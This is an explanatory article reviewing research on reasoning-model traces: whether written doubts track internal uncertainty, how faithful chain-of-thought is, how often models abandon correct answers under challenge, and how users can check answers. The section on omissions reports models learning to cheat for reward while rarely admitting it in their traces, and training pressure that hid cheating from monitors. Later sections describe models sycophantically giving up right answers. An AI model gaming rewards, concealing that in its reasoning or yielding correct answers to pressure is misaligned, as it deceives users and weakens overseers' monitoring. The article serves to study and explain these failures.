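Zhao and colleagues partly avoided this problem in another test, in which they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps all at once and prompted the model again with what was left. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. A model that already has a finished trace can therefore do without much of it, but the experiment did not test whether the model could have written the useful half without the other half.

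In one experiment, researchers trained the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron3-Nano on 300 shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its reasoning shrank from 732 tokens to 488, so some of the text was evidently unnecessary even for producing the rest. (The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 66%, but a drop from 732 to 488 is 33%.)

A model can also write a correct check and then ignore it. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which they had corrupted the earlier steps and the model checked them correctly but still gave the wrong answer. They then shifted the model's activations during the check towards the pattern typical of high-scoring steps. At best, this recovered about 51% of the correct answers. That figure should be compared with the effect of random shifts, since any disturbance might change an answer that was already wrong. In a related test, which aimed to make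 models disregard a corrupted step, random shifts of the same size corrected between 21% and 77% of wrong answers. Models clearly do sometimes ignore their own correct checks, but it is less clear that the researchers found the internal mechanism responsible.

### Do doubts come when the model is unsure?

A doubt can reflect real uncertainty without affecting the answer. Boppana and colleagues tested whether doubts and uncertainty coincide. They used probes that predict the final answer from R1's activations to estimate the model's confidence throughout each trace. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each step of R1's MMLU-Redux traces as a reconsideration, a sudden realization, a backtrack or none of these. They then compared traces in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90% with all the others.

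| Per 100 steps | Always confident | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Realizations | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracks | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.5 |

According to the abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the model's internal belief. The table supports a much weaker claim. Doubts were about twice as frequent when the model was less sure, but R1 also reconsidered in traces where the probe never registered any real uncertainty.

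If doubts cause a model to change its answer, they should appear before the change. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20% in the probability of the leading answer and checked for doubts within ten steps. In R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as elsewhere, which suggests that the answer changed before the text did. R1 showed no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond, and in gpt-oss-120b the doubts tended to come before the jump. The results also changed substantially with the window length and the minimum jump size, so it remains unclear which comes first.

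In individual traces, some doubts leave the model's answer unchanged and others come with a new answer. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90%. When asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code, R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a new answer.

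The type of question made a large difference. Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini read each partial trace and name the answer reached so far, if any. They compared how fast the probe and Gemini improved as the trace went on. A gap near 0 between the two rates means that the internal answer and the written one develop together.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
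| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1's reasoning on recall questions was largely performative, while on graduate-level science questions its text kept pace with its internal answer. The contrast was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, so R1's result may not hold for every model.

### What the trace leaves out

The best-known experiments on omissions are in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Researchers added a hint about the answer to a question. If the model switched to the hinted answer, it had evidently used the hint, and they checked whether it mentioned the hint in its trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

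A trace of this kind might contain several doubts and a calculation that ends on the hinted answer, without mentioning the hint. The doubts could then be real steps in the text and still mislead readers about why the answer changed.

The same team tried to get models to mention hints more often by using more reinforcement learning on correct answers. Mentions became somewhat more common and then levelled off. The team also trained models in environments where cheating could earn a high score. The models learned to cheat, and in most of these environments they almost never mentioned it in their traces.

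These rates are more than a year old and depend on the method. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mentioned such cues much more often than ordinary models did, but cautions that this doesn't make them highly faithful in absolute terms. A language model judged whether each trace mentioned the cue, and rewording its instructions changed the rates for all models. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes, citing later work, that a model can look faithful in a hint test but still be hard to monitor because its trace omits other important factors.

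Training can also change what a trace reveals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Mentions of cheating fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating not mentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

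In a comparable run without this pressure, talk of cheating stayed about the same, which suggests the pressure was the cause. These figures concern cheating rather than doubts, but they suggest that penalizing the word "wait" might make a model's traces show less doubt without making the model waver any less.

### When a model has to write its working

Hints are a hard test for reasoning traces because using one takes almost no reasoning. In a LessWrong reply to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a commenter argued that a model can pick up an obvious hint within a single forward pass, the computation behind one token. But a model can't complete a plan or a proof with many dependent steps in one pass, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Anthropic's researchers accept part of this point, since they limit their conclusion to settings like theirs,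 where the task doesn't require written reasoning.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made a broader version of the argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It agrees that nobody should take everything in a trace at face value, but considers complete faithfulness a very high bar. It asks instead whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggest that they might. METR compares the trace to a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, rather than to a story about its own thoughts.

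There is good evidence that models' accuracy depends on written reasoning. In 35 combinations of model and benchmark, Li and colleagues found an average accuracy of 27.0% without it and 68.6% with it. This is compatible with a near-zero effect from overwriting one step, because a trace can be essential as a whole even if the model could do without almost any single sentence in it.

Li and colleagues also report that traces help most where their agreement score is lowest, which would suggest that written reasoning is least faithful where models most need it. However, the correlation of −0.42 depends on ProsQA, a planning benchmark on which models almost always failed without written reasoning. Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09 and not distinguishable from zero.

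The argument from necessity shows that the computation must depend on some of the written steps, but not which ones, so it doesn't establish that the doubts matter. A model might need to write out the partial products but not the "Wait" between them.

### Where a doubt is likely to matter

Visible doubts usually don't change the answer to a recall question. The model often favours its eventual answer from the first step, and R1 sometimes discussed every option repeatedly while the probe's output stayed the same. Doubts probably don't affect simple choices such as picking a tool either, since Qwen3-4B's forced answer almost never changed on those.

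Doubts are more likely to affect the answer in problems with many dependent steps, such as competition mathematics and difficult science questions. In these problems the answer tends to develop as the model writes, so a doubt can change the work that follows, especially if the model then tries a new method or recalculates a step instead of repeating earlier work.

Even on such problems, an effect on the current answer may not last. Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted false admissions of error, and the model they tested recovered from almost all of them as long as it was free to continue. Most of the re-checks that Kang and colleagues collected confirmed the earlier answer.

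## What can a user do when the model wavers?

The easiest response to a wavering model is to ask it "Are you sure?" In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues, this question alone could make language models change their answers, often for the worse. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2024) described similar wavering in models that had to review their own answers. Both studies predate most of today's reasoning models.

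### Challenging a correct answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine newer models on the 700 questions of MT-Consistency. When a model's first answer was right, they gave it eight challenges in a row, none of which offered evidence. These were the same eight challenges as in their study of trace-answer mismatches. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

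| Model | Right first answers | Share abandoned at least once |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 621 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 5.7% |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 13.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 40.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 52.3% |

The risk from a single challenge is much smaller than these figures. Across all follow-up rounds, Claude 4.5 was right 86% of the time and the other models 90% to 99%. In 978 of the 1,108 conversations with a change, the model returned to the right answer at least once, but in 369 of those it then abandoned it again.

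Several models were more accurate in the follow-up rounds than on their first answers. Li and colleagues suggest that these models used the extra rounds to fix errors, but the challenged conversations included no wrong first answers to fix. In the paper's counts, the number of challenged conversations equals the number of right first answers for every model.

The experiment shows how often a challenge turns a right answer into a wrong one, but not how often it corrects a wrong one. This matters to a user, who doesn't know whether the first answer was right. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro forced models to reconsider, some became more accurate and others less.

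The paper sorts the changes into five types of failure. In self-doubt, the model changes its answer after plain doubt or disagreement. In social conformity, it does so after a claim of expertise, consensus or agreement. Emotional susceptibility follows a complaint or an insult, and suggestion hijacking follows a suggested wrong answer. Reasoning fatigue is a pattern of repeated or late changes. Li and colleagues report that self-doubt and social conformity account for half of all failures.

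But the first four types depend mainly on which challenge came just before the change, and they don't all cover the same number of challenges:

| Type | Challenges covered | Share of changes | Share expected if all challenges worked equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | 2 | 30.5% | 25% |
| Social conformity | 3 | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| Emotional susceptibility | 2 | 25.1% | 25% |
| Suggestion hijacking | 1 | 14.0% | 12.5% |

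The table leaves out fatigue because its 239 cases are conversations already counted under the other types. The remaining shares are close to what eight equally effective challenges would produce, so they provide little evidence about the models' particular weaknesses.

Li and colleagues also report that naming a wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model. In the failure counts, this type of challenge stands out only for Grok-4.1, where it accounts for 44 of 92 changes. Even so, a user who wants a second look loses nothing by asking a neutral question that doesn't mention a suspected answer.

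### Offering a counterargument

A user can also give the model a reason to doubt its answer. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models resist arguments for wrong answers. Each model wrote arguments of one to ten sentences for wrong options in 2,052 multiple-choice questions. In a fresh session, the model answered the question, and if it was right, it read one of the arguments and answered again. One version of the prompt did not say who wrote the argument, while the other said that the model had written it in an earlier session.

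| Model | Right answers abandoned, no author given | Right answers abandoned, attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |

All seven models ran with reasoning switched off, so the rates may be lower for models that reason before answering. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers after one argument in this experiment, but only 5.7% over eight challenges in the other. The questions and settings also differed, but an argument gives a model something specific to agree with, which "Are you sure?" doesn't.

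Every model changed its answer more often when the argument was presented as its own, by 7.1 percentage points on average. So if a user writes "but earlier you said it was 398", the model may adopt 398 even though it had already withdrawn that result as a false alarm.

An argument's length made little difference on average, with one-sentence arguments succeeding 48.4% of the time and ten-sentence arguments 50.2%. The subject mattered far more, as success rates ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that this is because mathematical answers are easier to verify, while plausible counterarguments are easier to build in the humanities.

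Users sometimes paste a second model's objection into the first conversation. Wrong arguments from other models were about as effective as those the model wrote itself (48.6% against 50.2%). The models least likely to change their answers also wrote the most persuasive wrong arguments. Arguments by GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemma-4-26B changed other models' right answers at least 57% of the time. If the first model changes its answer after a strong model's objection, the change is therefore poor evidence that the objection was correct.

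### Can the model still see its earlier reasoning?

Asking a model why it changed its mind makes sense only if it can still read the trace where it did so, which many models could not do until recently. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-5.6 models can reuse reasoning from earlier turns by default, while earlier models by default use only the current turn's reasoning.

Anthropic made a similar change. According to its *Context windows* page, the API keeps earlier thinking for Opus models from 4.5 onwards, Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. For older models, the API removes the thinking from earlier turns before passing the conversation to the model.

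Even a model that normally keeps its reasoning can lose access to it. For example, Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's thinking. If someone switches from Fable to Opus mid-conversation, the API leaves out the old thinking without an error message, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. The same happens when a fallback model takes over after a refusal. For Gemini 3, the developer's software has to send back encrypted "thought signatures" to maintain the full context, according to Google's *Thought signatures*.

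A chat app may handle old reasoning differently. Anthropic says that apps such as claude.ai can also drop the oldest parts of a long conversation.

A model that has lost its reasoning trace still has its earlier answers, so it can produce a plausible explanation for them without any record of how it reached them. For example, a model might pick a secret word for a guessing game and write it only in its trace. If the trace is gone in the next turn, the model has to infer a word that fits its replies so far, and the user may not notice.

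A user who wants to discuss a particular step can paste it into the message. But the results on attribution suggest that this may make the model more likely to accept the step, so it helps if the user asks for a check without endorsing the step.

### Warning signs in the trace

If the trace is visible, a user could look for signs that the reasoning is going wrong. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, searched for such signs in logic puzzles. The model has to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause of a formula true. For example, the formula

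$$(A \lor B) \land (\lnot A \lor B)$$

is satisfiable, because both clauses are true whenever $B$ is true. A program labelled each sentence of the trace by its function, such as checking a clause or backtracking, which here means rejecting an earlier assumption.

The main comparison pairs 105 wrong traces from Llama3-8B with correct traces from Qwen3-14B on the same puzzles. The wrong traces were less than half as long, spent more of their sentences on checking (61% against 49%) and started to give the answer earlier. Sourav and Balwani call this "premature verification collapse". However, the two models may write differently whether or not they are right. The supplement compares wrong and correct traces from the same model on the same puzzles, which removes that problem:

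| Model | Checking, wrong traces | Checking, correct traces | Backtracking, wrong traces | Backtracking, correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.7% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 63.4% | 65.6% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| OLMo2-13B | 72.8% | 79.9% | 3.2% | 0.9% |

Within each model, wrong traces contained slightly less checking than correct ones, so the extra checking in the main comparison probably reflects the difference between Llama and Qwen. Backtracking is still a sign of a wrong answer, since it was more common in the wrong traces of all three models. Puzzle difficulty can't explain this, because each pair of traces shares a puzzle. But as with reasoning shifts, the backtracking may result from an error rather than cause it.

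The difference is too small to tell whether a single trace is wrong. Llama3-8B's traces average about 41 sentences, so a wrong one contains roughly 1.6 backtracking sentences and a correct one 0.8. For Llama3-70B, the figures are about 0.6 and 0.2, so many of its wrong traces contain none. These three models don't have the R1-style habit of writing "wait", and in models that do, an extra backtrack may be even weaker evidence of an error.

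Sourav and Balwani also built a detector from these and similar features. It flagged 80% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the answer appeared, 78% of OLMo2-13B's and 36% of Llama3-70B's. They don't report how many correct traces it flagged, which matters because a detector that flagged every trace would score 100% on this measure.

### Asking how confident the model is

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked four reasoning models to state their confidence in each answer as a number from 0 to 100. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all released by early 2025. To see whether the numbers meant anything, they grouped the answers by stated confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

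$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is one group of answers, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average stated confidence. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and 60 of them are right, the error is 30 percentage points.

The models often stated a confidence above 85% when they were wrong. Their calibration looked good on easy benchmarks, where nearly every answer was right, and poor on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which none of them reached 40% accuracy. A model that always stated about 90% confidence would show the same pattern. Claude was the best calibrated of the four, and its calibration error depended least on its accuracy.

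Developers could set the reasoning effort for two of the models, Claude and o3-mini. On average across the benchmarks, higher effort improved both accuracy and calibration. The abstract's claim that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning holds where extra reasoning helps little. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly with more effort, while calibration error rose much more.

It also holds for questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. Going from low to high effort raised the models' confidence in their wrong answers by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

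Mei and colleagues also gave a fresh session the question, the trace and the answer, and asked it for a new confidence level without changing the answer. Average calibration got slightly worse when the request was neutral but improved when the session was asked to find flaws, especially on SimpleQA. In one example, a model dated a commission by the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence. The correct year was 1969, and the critical review lowered the confidence to 20%.

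Reviews made o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 better calibrated but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. On a chemistry question that Claude got wrong, its stated confidence rose from 90% to 95% in all three versions of the review, including the two that told it to look for flaws.

Better calibration after a critical review also doesn't prove that the reviewer found the errors. Asking for flaws can lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. On a benchmark where most answers are wrong, that alone reduces the calibration error. On StrategyQA, where most answers were right, the strictest version of the review made calibration worse.

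Developers with access to token probabilities can measure confidence without asking for it. Li and colleagues did this, and found that the measure hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, it rated the right answer higher only about 54% of the time. The scores also clustered around 96%, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. Part of the cause is arithmetic, since the formula averages over the whole phrase "The correct answer: X":

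$$\text{confidence} = (p_{\text{The}} \cdot p_{\text{correct}} \cdot p_{\text{answer}} \cdot p_{:} \cdot p_X)^{1/5}$$

The first four tokens are nearly certain, because the prompt asks for them. If each has a probability of 100%, a letter with a probability of 82% still gets a score of 96%. This narrows the range of scores but doesn't change their order, so it can't explain why the scores rank answers so poorly.

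The scores were somewhat better at predicting which right answers would change under pressure. Those with low confidence changed 8.8% of the time, and those with high confidence about 4% to 5%. Nikeghbal and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary text, where answers that later changed contained more hedging from the start. Hesitant wording may therefore be a reason to check an answer elsewhere instead of challenging the model, which could make it give up a right answer.

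### Running the question again

A fresh session starts without the false alarms of the first trace or any pressure from the user. If several runs give the same answer, it is more likely to be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence if the runs tend to make the same mistake.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model gets 74% of a user's questions right, and the user asks each question five times. Suppose first that every run on every question has a 74% chance of being right, and that errors are independent. The chance that at least three of the five runs are right is

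$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.74^k\, 0.26^{5-k} \approx 0.886$$

Suppose instead that there are two kinds of question. On 80 out of 100, each run has a 90% chance of being right. On the other 20, the model has learned something false, and each run gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. A single run is still right 74% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

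| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One run is right | 74% | 74% |
| Majority of 5 runs is right | 88.6% | 79.5% |
| All 5 runs agree | 22% | 59% |
| Answer is right when all 5 agree | over 99% | 80% |
| Majority of 21 runs is right | about 99% | 80% |

When runs share errors, they agree far more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct. More runs don't help, because they only repeat what the model has learned.

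Real models are probably closer to the second case. Bulut could predict which DeepSeek-R1 attempts were correct largely from the question's difficulty, so errors cluster on particular questions. A wrong label in training or a common misconception in the training text would also affect every run in the same way.

In an extreme example from Sourav and Balwani, Llama3-70B had declared 52 unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. When they told it that its answer might be wrong and asked it to solve each formula again from scratch, it corrected only 6, and its overall accuracy fell from 13.3% to 10.0%. Those percentages fit a set of 60 formulas, with 8 right answers before the retry and 6 after. If the set was that size, the 6 corrections account for every right answer after the retry, so the model changed all 8 of its original right answers to wrong ones.

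With a more specific prompt, the model corrected 44 of the 52. The prompt instructed it to split each formula into cases and look for contradictions, which is how one proves that no solution exists. But the prompt also included a hint that the formula might be unsatisfiable, with an instruction to try to prove this. Every formula in the test was unsatisfiable, so a model that just took the hint and answered "unsatisfiable" each time would have scored 100%. The test would need to include satisfiable formulas to show that the method made the difference rather than the hint.

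Varying a question can reveal things that repeating it can't. A user can change the numbers in a problem to ones with a known answer, or ask the model to solve it by a different method. If the model has memorized 48 as the answer for one triangle, it will probably give 48 every time, but it may correctly solve a triangle with different measurements. It is also worth asking a second model, ideally without showing it the first model's answer, though it may have learned the same misconception.

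### Checking the answer outside the model

A user can sometimes settle a question with a calculation, a program or a source when more conversation with the model can't. In the constructed trace, the model wavers between 408 and 398 for 17 × 24. The user can confirm 408 by dividing it by 24, which gives 17, without reading the trace or knowing why the model wavered.

A user can also use an outside check to resolve a conflict between the trace and the final answer. Accuracy fell when Li, Krishnan and Padman simply went with the trace, so that is not a safe fix.

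Some answers are much easier to check than others. If a model claims that a formula is satisfiable, it can give values for the variables, and anyone can check them against each clause. If it claims that a formula with 20 variables is unsatisfiable, a direct check has to rule out all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of values. Sourav and Balwani accepted a "satisfiable" answer only if a solver confirmed the model's values. For "unsatisfiable" answers, they checked only that the verdict matched the solver's, so a correct verdict could rest on a faulty proof.

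A user can often make an answer easier to check by asking for evidence with it. A model that claims to have fixed a bug can supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and the user can run it. The test may be wrong or too easy, so it should include a case whose correct result the user already knows. For a factual claim, the user can ask for the source and the exact passage, then open the source to check that the passage is there and supports the claim.

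Models with tools can do some of this themselves. GPT-5.6, for example, can write and run a program that calls other tools and processes their results. Such a program calculates more reliably than the model does when it writes out a calculation token by token, but it may still solve the wrong problem. OpenAI warns developers that the final message is separate from the program's output and can omit something the program returned correctly. Users can catch such omissions by comparing the two whenever the app shows both.

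Calculation is least useful in some of the subjects where models change their answers most easily. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, models gave up right answers 74.7% of the time in professional law. For a legal question, a user can instead read the statute or judgment the answer depends on, or ask someone who knows the field.
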